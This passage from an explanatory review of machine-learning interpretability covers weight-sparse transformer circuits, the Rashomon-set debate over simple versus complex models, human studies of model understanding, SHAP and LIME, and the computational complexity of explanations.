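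According to a formula that Korznikov and colleagues fitted to 35 networks, limiting the number of active neurons to 8 instead of 64 raises the loss by only about 3 per cent, and making the layers 2.3 times as wide cancels the increase.

### Training with most weights at zero

OpenAI researchers have instead restricted the weights. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They kept all the weights at first, then gradually reduced the number. In their sparsest networks, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also allowed only about a quarter of the activations to be nonzero.

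To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks in which the network chose between two ways of continuing a program. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit, meaning the smallest part of the network that could still do the task with a loss of 0.15 when every deleted unit was held at its average activation. They measured a circuit's size by counting the nonzero weights between its remaining units, then took the geometric mean over the tasks. At the same overall loss on Python code, the circuits in a sparse network were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary one.

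One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The whole circuit has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. An attention layer then finds the mark and copies its type to the end of the string.

With the total number of weights fixed, setting more of them to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. When Gao and colleagues widened a network while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, the circuits got smaller and the predictions improved. Doubling the number of neurons, for example, halves the average number of connections per neuron and gives training more places to put them.

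Sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary networks of the same capability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models. The researchers also could not keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, describes this as still difficult.

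Large sparse networks are expensive to train, so they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one and learned to translate between the two networks' activations at each layer. When they changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change back, the ordinary network became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A similar edit on another task had a weaker effect. These results are preliminary, but they suggest that sparse networks could be useful even if large ones remain too expensive to train.

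### Whether a label is right

A small circuit with sensible labels can still be a wrong account of the network. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the work on three language tasks and again found smaller circuits in sparse networks, clearly on two tasks and less consistently on the third. Drori then ran the pruning procedure on a nonsense task, in which the correct continuation of a phrase such as "when Leo ran" was "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. The procedure found a circuit of about 30 units that was right more than 95 per cent of the time, although the network had never learned this rule. The circuit for the real task, choosing "he" or "she", had about 10 units.

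Some units also changed their role after pruning. One was positive for men's names in the full network but negative for women's names in the pruned one. Another task was to predict whether "him" or "her" refers to the first of two people. Drori extracted the circuits for this task using only sentences with one man and one woman, where either name is enough to determine the right pronoun. On sentences with two men or two women, the full network gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent, while many of the circuits gave it a probability of almost zero.

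Drori set deleted units to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages, which may be more reliable. The finding is about pruning and does not show that sparse training fails. In a comment on the article, a parameter decomposition researcher suggested that pruning can result in deletions whose effects happen to cancel, and recommended removing subsets chosen at random or to cause harm instead, as VPD does.

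An explanation is more convincing if it predicts something new. Gao and colleagues found that one network measured how deeply a list was nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. If so, a very long list should dilute the average and make the network close too few brackets. The network made this mistake, and its errors varied with the strength of the signal. Ordinary networks of similar capability made the same mistake.

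Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested labels for single weights. They set a weight to zero, found the places in a text where this changed the predictions most, and asked a language model to label the weight with a rule describing those places. For one weight, the rule was that the current token is "import" or "from". They counted a rule as correct if restoring the weight only where the rule held recovered at least 75 per cent of the weight's effect on the loss, restoring it everywhere else recovered no more than 25 per cent, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text.

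The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights whose rule passed. The last column requires a reliable pass across ten further samples of text.

| Network | Same text | New text | Reliable across ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

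In Pythia-70m, 12 per cent of the weights seemed to have a meaning on the text used to write the rules, but hardly any of those labels were still accurate on other text. In the sparse networks, close to half of the labels were. The percentages depend heavily on which language model writes the rules, but the four networks ranked in the same order with all four language models tested. The rules also cover only nearby tokens, so weights with more complicated roles would fail the test.

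These results are an exception to the usual view that a single weight can't be interpreted. But a rule describes when a weight matters, not what the weight contributes in those cases. Unlike a resistance, the weight also still has no value that could be measured outside the network.

### Planetary orbits without Newton's law

Physics allows a stricter test because the correct quantities are known. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions for new systems explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet, because they expected a network that already used Newton's mechanics to learn this easily.

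The predicted forces were poor. Vafa and colleagues searched for a formula that related them to the two masses and the distance between the bodies, and got a different one for each of five samples of solar systems. One of the formulas was

F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

where m₁ is one of the masses. Newton's law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². The same search recovered Newton's law from a model that had received the true masses, positions and velocities.

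That comparison somewhat disadvantages the transformer. The force is proportional to the planet's mass, but the mass hardly affects the planet's own orbit, so the positions contain little information about it. This can't be the whole explanation, because three of the five formulas leave out the distance, which follows directly from the positions.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate token, so the network had to learn from scratch which bins were neighbours, and it learned this only roughly. Liu and colleagues instead gave the network the coordinates themselves and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to cope with its own small errors. On a simpler dataset of single planets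 around identical suns, this network predicted better than one using bins.

Whether the network represented Newton's forces accurately depended on how many past positions it could use. Liu and colleagues looked for physical quantities in its activations with linear probes and measured the fit by R², which is 1 for a perfect match. With 100 past positions, the probes found the size and shape of the elliptical orbit almost exactly (0.998) but the force less accurately (about 0.9), so the network resembled Kepler's description of the orbits. With only two, it resembled Newton's, since the probes found the force almost exactly (0.999) and the ellipse less accurately (about 0.9).

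A short calculation shows why two positions favour the force. If r(t) is the planet's position and Δt the time between measurements, then for small Δt

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where a is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. The network already has the two positions on the right, so the acceleration is all that it has to work out. But the equation also means that anyone could recover the acceleration by combining an accurate prediction with the two inputs. A linear probe might therefore find the force in any accurate network that still carries those inputs, whether or not the network calculates it as a separate step. Vafa and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by testing what the network does with a new task.

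Using only two positions also made the predictions worse. Fitting an ellipse to 100 positions averages out much of the noise, but when the force is calculated from two positions, their noise carries into the force and every later step.

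## Whether accuracy requires a complex model

The weight-sparse transformers were easier to read than ordinary ones, but they predicted worse for the same number of weights. Many researchers expect a model to lose accuracy whenever it has to be simple enough for a person to follow. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, replies that this is generally untrue. Rudin argues that for most tabular data (data in rows and columns, such as medical or criminal records) with noisy outcomes, very small models predict about as well as complicated ones.

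Part of the disagreement is about the word "simple". Rudin thinks Breiman had in mind linear models and the decision trees produced by CART, a 1984 algorithm that does not search for the best tree as a whole. Rudin also counts decision trees that a modern computer has optimised, and generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate curve for each input:

prediction = a + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …

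A linear model is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Other curves can capture patterns that a straight line can't, such as a risk of reoffending that falls with age and then levels off. "Interpretable" here means that a person can read the model's structure, even if the curves don't stand for any physical quantity.

Rudin's view comes partly from a project to predict fires and explosions in New York's manholes, using typed trouble tickets and cable records going back to the 1880s. Complex methods did no better than logistic regression, a linear model for yes-or-no outcomes. The power engineers could also understand the logistic model, and their comments helped correct the data.

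### What a restriction costs and what it saves

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, explain how both sides can be right. They do not define interpretability. They assume only that somebody has divided the models under consideration into interpretable ones and others, and that the modeller then picks whichever interpretable model fits the training data best. The error of the chosen model has two parts:

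error = lowest error possible in the class + extra error from choosing with limited data

Approximation error and estimation error are loosely analogous to bias and variance. Restricting the model class can never lower the approximation error, but it often lowers the estimation error, because a smaller class contains fewer models that fit the data by chance.

An example that is not in their paper shows how the balance between bias and variance can change. A clinic asks patients five yes-or-no questions, and the 32 possible combinations of answers are equally common. For each combination, 80 per cent of patients have the same condition, either ill or healthy. In 30 of the 32 combinations, the first answer alone indicates the more common condition. The flexible model is a table that lists, for each combination, the more common condition among past patients who gave those answers. The simple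 model uses only the first answer.

| Past patients | Per combination | Error of the full table | Error of the one-question rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 1 | 32% | 24% |
| 96 | 3 | 26% | 24% |
| 224 | 7 | 22% | 24% |
| Unlimited | – | 20% | 24% |

With 96 patients, the full table has an estimation error of 6 percentage points. The simple rule has almost none, so it is more accurate despite having 4 more points of approximation error. The full table becomes more accurate at 160 patients. If the first answer were a good guide in all 32 combinations, the table would never be more accurate than the rule. If the first answer were misleading in eight of them, the rule's error would be at least 35 per cent, and the table would be better even with one patient per combination.

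Accurate simple models can also be harder to compute. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of rules of the form "A or B or C", where each letter stands for a list of conditions that must all hold. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no fast algorithm can always find an accurate rule of this form. A fast algorithm exists if the rule may take an equivalent but longer form, which for three lists of five conditions has 125 clauses. So an accurate simple model may exist even when a standard algorithm fails to find one. Rudin makes this point against judging decision trees by the performance of CART.

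### Many models of nearly equal accuracy

Rudin's main argument concerns the Rashomon set, all the models that fit nearly as well as the best one. The name comes from Kurosawa's film *Rashomon*, in which four characters give different accounts of the same crimes. If L is the error on the training data and f̂ is the best model in the class, the set contains every model f with

L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

where θ is a tolerance that the analyst chooses. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to this set.

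*A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019) argues that a large Rashomon set (the models in a class that are nearly as good as the best) probably contains a simple model. For example, a class might have 100,000 models, of which 1,000 are in the Rashomon set. If 526 of the 100,000 are simple, and they are a random sample, the chance that none of them is in the set is 0.5 per cent. If the set had only 100 models, about 5,200 of the 100,000 would have to be simple for the chance to be as low.

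Simple models are not a random sample of complex ones, so Semenova and colleagues also prove a result under two other conditions. Every good complex model must have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model must change its error only slightly. These conditions already imply that some simple model is almost as accurate as the best complex one, because the best complex model must itself have a simple model close to it. If the Rashomon set is large, there are many such simple models, so it is easier to find one. Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

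They therefore looked for the predicted pattern in 38 datasets, using randomly drawn decision trees to estimate the Rashomon ratio with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, five algorithms ranging from logistic regression to random forests (averages of many decision trees) had accuracies within about 5 points of one another. The algorithms also performed alike on some datasets with small ratios. The first argument can't explain these results, because even the largest ratios were only around 10⁻³⁷ per cent. At that ratio, a random sample would need about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models to have a 99 per cent chance of including a good one.

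One easy test is therefore to run several standard algorithms. If they give similar results, it is probably worth searching for a simple model that does as well. However, the tolerance for counting a model as nearly as good is generous. With unlimited data, the clinic's one-question rule would fall within it, although the rule misclassifies almost 4 more patients in every 100 than the full table does.

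### Why noise helps simple models

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposes a reason why so many datasets have large Rashomon sets. Noise in the outcomes makes a model's measured error vary more from one dataset to the next. Complex models then do noticeably worse on new data than on the training data, and an analyst who sees this switches to a simpler class, in which a larger share of the models is close to the best.

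They tested several of these steps. On four datasets, they changed outcomes at random and chose the depth of a decision tree by its accuracy on held-out data. The more outcomes they changed, the shallower the best tree became. On 12 datasets, the number of nearly equally good trees rose on average as they added noise. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio fell as they moved to more complex model classes. They acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments.

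In the clinic example, suppose only 60 per cent of patients with the same answers have the same condition, instead of 80 per cent. With unlimited data, the full table's advantage over the one-question rule shrinks from 3.75 percentage points to 1.25. The number of patients the clinic needs before the table overtakes the rule rises from 160 to more than 1,800.

Rudin's further claim that complex neural networks have made no dent in many noisy problems "because they can't" is too strong as a general claim. In the clinic, noise makes the flexible model's advantage smaller and increases the amount of data needed for it to appear, but doesn't eliminate it. How noisy a problem is also depends on the inputs. An illness that is hard to predict from five answers may be easy to see on a scan.

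### What this means for coefficients

If many different models fit nearly equally well, the coefficients of the chosen one may be misleading. Breiman used this to argue against traditional statistics. Two statisticians could fit different models to the same data, find that both models pass the usual checks, and reach different conclusions about how nature works.

In linear regression, the coefficients within a given tolerance fill an ellipsoid, which is long in the directions that hardly affect the fit. Suppose two inputs and an outcome all have variance 1, the inputs have a correlation of 0.9, and the best coefficients are 0.2 and 0.2. Changing these by a and b raises the mean squared error by

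a² + b² + 1.8ab

Coefficients of 0.42 and −0.02 therefore raise the error by only 0.01, or 1 per cent of the outcome's variance. The second input was as important as the first, but now it has almost no effect and its sign is reversed.

The Rashomon set differs from the practical non-identifiability of reaction rates. With enough data, the confidence intervals for the rates would shrink around the best-fitting values, 0.2 and 0.2. The Rashomon set would stay the same size because its tolerance is fixed. A scientist with a correct model can use very small differences in fit to estimate a parameter, while someone who accepts any sufficiently accurate model ignores those differences.

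With limited data, those small differences may be unreliable. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) found that, among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that did best on validation data often did worse on test data, and vice versa. In genetics, *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) calls it established that equally accurate models of gene activity disagree about which genes matter. Some researchers therefore report a variable's importance across the whole Rashomon set, an approach that *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness* (2025) reviews.

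Rudin accepts the problem and recommends studying causes with separate methods that do not rely on the coefficients of any one model. The argument for simple predictive models therefore does not justify treating their coefficients as facts about the world. When many good models exist, a simple one is easier to find, but its coefficients are less likely to be the true ones.

### Comparisons on tabular data

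Sofie Goethals and colleagues compared simple and complex classifiers on 90 tabular datasets. The simple models were decision trees, sets of rules and logistic regressions with at most seven leaves, rules or coefficients. The complex ones included random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks. In the detailed results, the best complex model beat the best simple one on 69 per cent of the datasets. INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* reports the reverse, that a simple model could do the job without loss of accuracy on almost 70 per cent.

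The complex model's advantage was small on most datasets and very large on a few, while the simple model was clearly better on a few others. The advantage tended to be larger where a straight boundary separated the two classes poorly, and smaller where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, which fits the argument about noise.

The design favoured the complex models in two ways. The researchers picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test data, which helps the group with more candidates, in this case the complex one. The limit of seven also excluded many models that Rudin would call simple, and the comparison included no GAMs.

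GAMs do well in later comparisons. *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025) concludes that there is no strict trade-off for tabular data. According to *Rethinking GA2Ms* (Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues, 2026), that study compared seven kinds of GAM with linear models, decision trees and five black-box models on 20 datasets and found the GAMs competitive with the black boxes.

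Dimitriadis and colleagues tested a more flexible GAM on 300 datasets. Besides a curve for each input, this GAM has a surface for each pair of inputs, so it can represent a drug whose effect depends on age. It ranked 11th of 29 models on the 100 regression datasets, 7th of 32 on the 120 datasets with two classes, and 7th of 32 on the 80 with more than two. On average, both it and the top-ranked models were only slightly more accurate than an ordinary neural network.

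The model's interpretability is more doubtful. With 20 inputs, it has 20 curves and 190 surfaces. A reader can inspect any one of them but could hardly understand all 210 together. Dimitriadis and colleagues say that a version with only curves performed worse in their trials, so some of the accuracy depends on the surfaces, which are harder to read.

They also tested predictions outside the training data by removing a connected region from each of 22 regression datasets, training on the rest and predicting the missing region. They compared the GAM with LightGBM, a leading method that combines many decision trees. Accuracy, measured by R², fell less for the GAM on 18 of the 22. The average difference was 0.25, but two datasets account for more than half of the total, and the median was 0.12. A smooth curve gives a reasonable guess across a gap, whereas a tree predicts a constant until its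 next split.

### Foundation models for tables

Tabular foundation models, which are newer, could widen the gap again. A tabular foundation model is a large network already trained on many tables, often artificial ones. It takes a new table's training rows as input and predicts the outcomes of other rows without further fitting.

So far, the advantage of tabular foundation models over older black-box methods seems modest. *Real-Time Explanations for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares models on a standard collection of classification tasks by the area under the ROC curve. This is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. TabPFN v2, a leading foundation model, scored 0.872 and a random forest scored 0.851. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the newer TabPFN-3 with two tree-based methods on eight medical datasets.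 TabPFN-3 scored higher than both on four datasets, including diabetes (0.842 against 0.828 and 0.819), and lower on the other four, including intensive-care records (0.759 against 0.792 and 0.789). It scored almost the same with half its layers.

Tabular foundation models have no readable coefficients for a particular table. *A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* (2026) reports that TabPFN v2 can be interpreted only with post-hoc tools. In *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026) change the last step so that each prediction is an average of the outcomes in the training rows, with weights that users can see. On 55 datasets, the modified model was as accurate as existing foundation models. A doctor could use it to see which past patients a prediction relied on, although a large network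 still determines which patients count as similar.

### Images, language and long time series

Both sides of the debate expect face recognition to need a complex model. Rudin accepts that very complex networks dominate computer vision and language, and attributes this to a lack of noise, since the image itself determines whether it contains a chair. With little noise, a flexible model has less to overfit. Images also differ from tabular data in their inputs. A column in a medical table means the same thing for every patient, but a single pixel may show a chair in one photograph and a wall in the next. Moving the chair slightly changes thousands of pixels without changing the right answer, so a model that adds up one curve per pixel can't represent that answer well.

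In language tasks, the size of the accuracy gap between simple and complex models depends on the task. Atrey, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Accuracy-Interpretability Trade-Off*, predicted the one-to-five-star ratings that Amazon customers gave with their reviews. They used 10,000 reviews from each of four product categories and compared 26 combinations of methods. The table gives the percentage of ratings predicted exactly for some of these combinations. Random guessing would get 20 per cent. The logistic regression and the neural network used weighted word counts. BERT is a language model with, by their count, 184 million parameters, and it had already learned to rate product reviews.

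| Products | Logistic regression | Neural network | BERT | Logistic regression with BERT's rating as an extra input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phones | 48.1 | 48.8 | 53.8 | 53.7 |
| Office products | 53.8 | 54.6 | 55.8 | 59.0 |
| Automotive | 49.9 | 48.1 | 55.1 | 54.6 |
| Video games | 50.2 | 51.6 | 53.5 | 54.3 |

BERT beat logistic regression by between 2 and 6 percentage points. With the same word counts, the neural network was hardly better than logistic regression, and it was worse in one category. Most of BERT's advantage therefore probably came from its earlier training on other text. Across all 26 combinations, accuracy rose only weakly as interpretability fell. Star ratings are noisy because two customers can write nearly identical reviews and give different ratings. The result provides little evidence about tasks such as translation or programming, where no model small enough to read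 performs nearly as well as a large network.

Long time series can also favour complex models, because the outcome may depend on events spread over many earlier days. In the British rivers, for example, the LSTM was more accurate than the water model with fixed parameters. Part of that gap may come from errors in the water model's equations, which a better physical model of similar size could reduce.

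## Whether people find complex models harder to understand

Supporters of simple models usually assume that people understand them better, but only experiments on people can show whether this is true. The answer may also depend on what people are asked to do. Experimenters have measured whether people can predict a model's output, notice its mistakes and make better decisions with its help, and whether they feel they understand it. *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), which tests explanations of a program that identifies birds, points out that a person can name the bird correctly without foreseeing that the program will get it wrong, or the reverse.

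### Predicting the model's output

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes four experiments on apartment prices with 3,800 people recruited online. A linear model predicted the prices from either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its coefficients were either visible or hidden. The two-input and eight-input versions gave the same predictions for all but one of the test apartments, so differences in participants' behaviour came from how the model was presented.

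In the first two experiments, participants guessed what the model would predict. Their guesses were most accurate when they could see the two-input model's coefficients and least accurate when they could see the eight-input model's. People who saw no coefficients fell in between. Eight coefficients probably require too much mental arithmetic, while people who see no coefficients can guess from the model's predictions for similar apartments.

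A study of public policy found no such advantage for simple models. Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022), in *It's Just Not That Simple*, recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in property. The education systems predicted whether a Portuguese pupil would fail the final year, and the housing systems whether a house near Seattle would sell for at least $645,000. Each participant used one simple model and one black box, in random order:

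- a decision tree, shown as a diagram
- a linear regression, shown as a formula
- a random forest with no further explanation
- a random forest with SHAP, a post-hoc method that shows how much each input contributed to a prediction

For each system, participants predicted its output for one pupil or house, then named the input that most affected its outputs overall. They also rated how well they understood the system and how confusing it was.

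Neither task showed a significant difference between simple models and black boxes in either setting, but individual systems did differ. In the housing setting, people predicted the output less accurately with the linear regression or the unexplained random forest than with the tree. The table gives the percentage of people who named the most important input, calculated from the published answer counts.

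| System | Education | Housing |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78 | at most 39 |
| Linear regression | 94 | 85 |
| Random forest | 87 | 63 |
| Random forest with SHAP | 96 | 85 |

The tree did worst because many people chose the input at its top or at the end of a branch, even though the instructions listed how important each input was. Some participants also thought the question was about the individual pupil or house, so these percentages may be too low.

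Every participant saw the list of important inputs, even for the black boxes, and that list directly answers the second question. The study is therefore better evidence that a formula or diagram adds little to such a list than that people understand a random forest without the list. With only one question of each kind per system, the study could also have missed a modest difference.

The tasks also differed in difficulty. Common sense is often enough to guess whether a pupil with poor first-year grades will fail, whereas estimating the price a model will predict for an apartment requires some idea of the model's coefficients. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) argues that using a simpler type of model is neither necessary nor sufficient for people to understand the model.

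### Which kinds of complexity slow people down

In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) varied the complexity of written rules one aspect at a time. The rules described which foods or medicines suited imaginary aliens, so participants had no prior knowledge to rely on. Each of the six experiments recruited 150 people, of whom 52 to 70 passed the practice questions and stayed in the analysis.

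New concepts slowed people down the most. A concept might be a named condition, defined once as a combination of symptoms and then used in other rules. Each additional concept added about 6 seconds to the time people needed to answer correctly, compared with about 1 second for each additional line. Repeating the same condition in several rules had no clear effect.

People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out the combination each time than when the rules named it and defined it separately. Lage and colleagues suggest that separate definitions may make the rules harder to scan.

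None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy, perhaps because participants were told to put accuracy before speed and took longer over difficult rules. The type of question mattered more. People were slower and less accurate when they had to work out whether changing one fact would change the result than when they only had to apply the rules. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) also found lower accuracy on questions about changing a fact, and notes that earlier studies reached different conclusions about whether people understand rules or linear models better.

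The results suggest that the number of parameters is a poor predictor of how hard a model is to use. However, the rules were handmade and short enough to read in full, so the results don't show how people would cope with a model of thousands of rules.

### Noticing mistakes and making decisions

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people who can predict a model's output also notice when it is wrong. They used an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms raised its prediction by $700,000.

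Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this prediction less than those who could not. The same thing happened in a second experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels. The researchers had used the coefficients to work out which apartments the model would get wrong, so seeing the coefficients helped people who were looking for errors, but not people who were estimating prices.

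In the third experiment, participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model, and the difference disappeared. This suggested that the coefficients might distract people from the unusual layout, or that people who had just predicted the model's high price might stay close to that number.

The fourth experiment removed the step in which people predicted the model's output, but those who saw the coefficients still corrected the model less, so the second explanation can't account for the whole effect. When a message warned participants about the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, they corrected the model more, and seeing the coefficients no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that the coefficients had distracted them.

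Visible coefficients did not improve decisions about ordinary apartments either. People with any version of the model estimated prices better than people without one, but they would have done better still by copying its predictions. They followed the visible two-input model no more closely than the hidden eight-input one. The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction m:

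weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |m − first estimate|

Someone who first guesses $1.0 million, sees a prediction of $1.4 million and settles on $1.2 million gives the prediction a weight of 0.5. The average weight did not differ significantly between these two versions.

These experiments tested members of the public on one type of model and a few unusual apartments. An estate agent might notice a third bathroom immediately, whether or not they saw the model's coefficients.

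### Feeling that one understands

People's impressions often differ from their performance. In the first apartment experiment, participants were slightly more confident in the visible two-input model than in the hidden eight-input one (by 0.25 on a five-point scale), but they followed both models equally closely. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

In Bell and colleagues' study, people in both settings found the simple models more confusing than the black boxes. The discussion reports no difference between the two kinds of model on any of the four measures, but the paper's statistical tests contradict this. In the education setting, confused participants were also worse at predicting the output, except with the unexplained random forest, which came with the least information.

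People can also find one form of a model easier than another when they understand both equally well. *How Simple Can It Get?* (2026) showed people a compact formula and three simplified rules for financial decisions. For each of the four forms, 92 to 100 per cent of answers about an input's effect were correct, but people found the rules easier than the formula. Finance and risk professionals most often preferred a rule the paper calls directional, while AI researchers mostly preferred rules that add up points.

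Preferences still matter because people may refuse to use a model they can't question. In *Explainability Versus Accuracy of Machine Learning Models*, Hammann and Wouters (2025) studied experts at a German carmaker who estimate what new products will cost to make. The experts mostly preferred linear regression, or estimates based on similar past products, to a more accurate method that combines many decision trees. They cared more about explanations when a project was unpredictable or at an early stage. The study covers which models the experts wanted to use and how explainable they found them, so it doesn't show that they understood the simpler ones correctly.

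### What post-hoc explanations add

SHAP, the post-hoc method in the study by Bell and colleagues, assigns each input a Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It reveals the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages how much each input changes the expected output. Another common method, LIME, fits a simple model to the complex model's predictions for inputs similar to the one being explained.

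Two correct methods of explaining a model can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose an alarm sounds if there is smoke or heat, and both are present. Removing the smoke would not stop the alarm, so a method that changes one input at a time gives smoke no importance. But smoke alone is enough to set off the alarm, so another method could give smoke as the complete explanation.

The Shapley value of smoke is between these two. If smoke and heat are independent and each is present half the time, the alarm sounds with probability 3/4 before anything is known. Revealing the smoke first raises this by 1/4, and revealing it after the heat adds nothing, so the Shapley value of smoke is 1/8, as is that of heat. A user who saw only one of these explanations could easily misunderstand the alarm.

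Other disagreements come from approximation. Suppose a model's output is zero until x reaches 5 and then rises by 1 per unit of x. A straight line fitted between x = 3 and x = 5 has a slope of zero, while one fitted between x = 0 and x = 8 has a slope of about 0.32. Both ranges are centred on x = 4, but only the second line makes x appear to matter there. LIME has the same problem, because its explanation depends on which inputs count as similar. In O'Hagan's machine, β also depended on the range of efforts.

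Critics cited by Bell and colleagues object that such approximations may not reflect the model's real calculation, and researchers have deliberately built models that fool both LIME and SHAP. In the experiment, people predicted the random forest's output best with SHAP in the housing domain, but best without it in the education domain.

*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) tested how errors in explanations affect people's ability to predict an AI system. Participants predicted how the system would classify artificial time series, using explanations that highlighted part of each series. The researchers knew the true decision rule, so they could control how often the highlighting was correct. A moderate loss of correctness made predictions worse, but further losses changed little. Even with fully correct explanations, only some participants predicted the system well, so an explanation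 can be faithful to the model and still be unclear to the reader.

Some researchers replace the human participants with another model. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one language model to predict another's outputs, with and without explanations, and measures how useful the explanations are by how much the predictions improve. The paper cites earlier evidence that such scores agree with human ratings. But a trained model can learn patterns that no person would notice, so a high score is weaker evidence that the explanations help people than an experiment on people would be.

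Explanations written by language models can also be wrong. Most of the labels that a language model wrote for individual network weights failed Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's tests.

### The cost of an exact explanation

An exact explanation can take too long to calculate, even for a computer. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) proposes comparing types of model by how hard it is to answer questions about their decisions, such as how few inputs would have to change to reverse a decision.

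Suppose a lender uses a linear model with five yes-or-no inputs, where yes counts as 1 and no as 0:

score = 4 × job + 3 × home + 2 × savings − 5 × missed payment − 1 × recent move − 4

The lender approves a loan if the score is at least zero. An applicant has a job, a missed payment and a recent move, but no home or savings. The score is 4 − 5 − 1 − 4 = −6, so the lender rejects the application.

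1. Calculate how much changing each answer would raise the score. Having no missed payment would add 5, owning a home 3, having savings 2 and not having moved 1. Losing the job would lower the score.
2. Make the most helpful change. Without the missed payment, the score is −1, which is still too low.
3. Make the next most helpful change. With a home as well, the score is 2, and the lender approves the loan.

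The answer is therefore two changes. The method is fast even with thousands of inputs, because in a linear model each change affects the score independently of the others.

In a neural network, the effects of changing different inputs can depend on one another. For example, a network could take a list of road junctions with cameras and output "yes" only if every road has a camera at one or both ends. If there are no cameras at first, the smallest change that gives "yes" is to add cameras at the smallest set of junctions that covers every road. Finding that set is a version of vertex cover, a problem that has no fast method for all cases unless P = NP. Barceló and colleagues use vertex cover to prove that finding the smallest change that alters the output is hard for networks in general.

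The decision can also be explained by listing answers that guarantee it, whatever the applicant's other answers are. A missed payment combined with no home guarantees rejection, because the score then can't exceed −3. A missed payment combined with either no savings or a recent move also guarantees it. No single answer is enough, so the decision has three different explanations that are equally short and equally correct.

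In *Local vs. Global Interpretability*, Bassan, Amir and Katz (2024) extend this to sets of inputs that are enough to determine the model's decision for every applicant. The table combines their results with those of Barceló and colleagues. "Fast" means the time grows moderately with the size of the model, and "hard" means that, under standard assumptions, no method is fast in all cases.

| Question | Decision tree | Linear model | Neural network |
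|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes that reverse a decision | fast | fast | hard |
| Fewest inputs that guarantee one decision | hard | fast | harder still |
| Fewest inputs that determine every decision | fast | hard | hard |
| Share of possible cases approved when some inputs are fixed | fast | hard | hard |

Networks are never the easiest to explain, but neither trees nor linear models are always easier than the other. The last row does not show that a fast method can closely approximate the share for a linear model but not for a network.

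The third row may seem surprising, since anyone can read a linear model's coefficients. But finding out whether a recent move ever affects the lender's decision requires checking whether the other terms can bring the score to exactly zero without it. Here they can, because a job alone gives 4 − 4 = 0. With many inputs and large coefficients, this means finding numbers that add up to a given total, which is also a hard problem.

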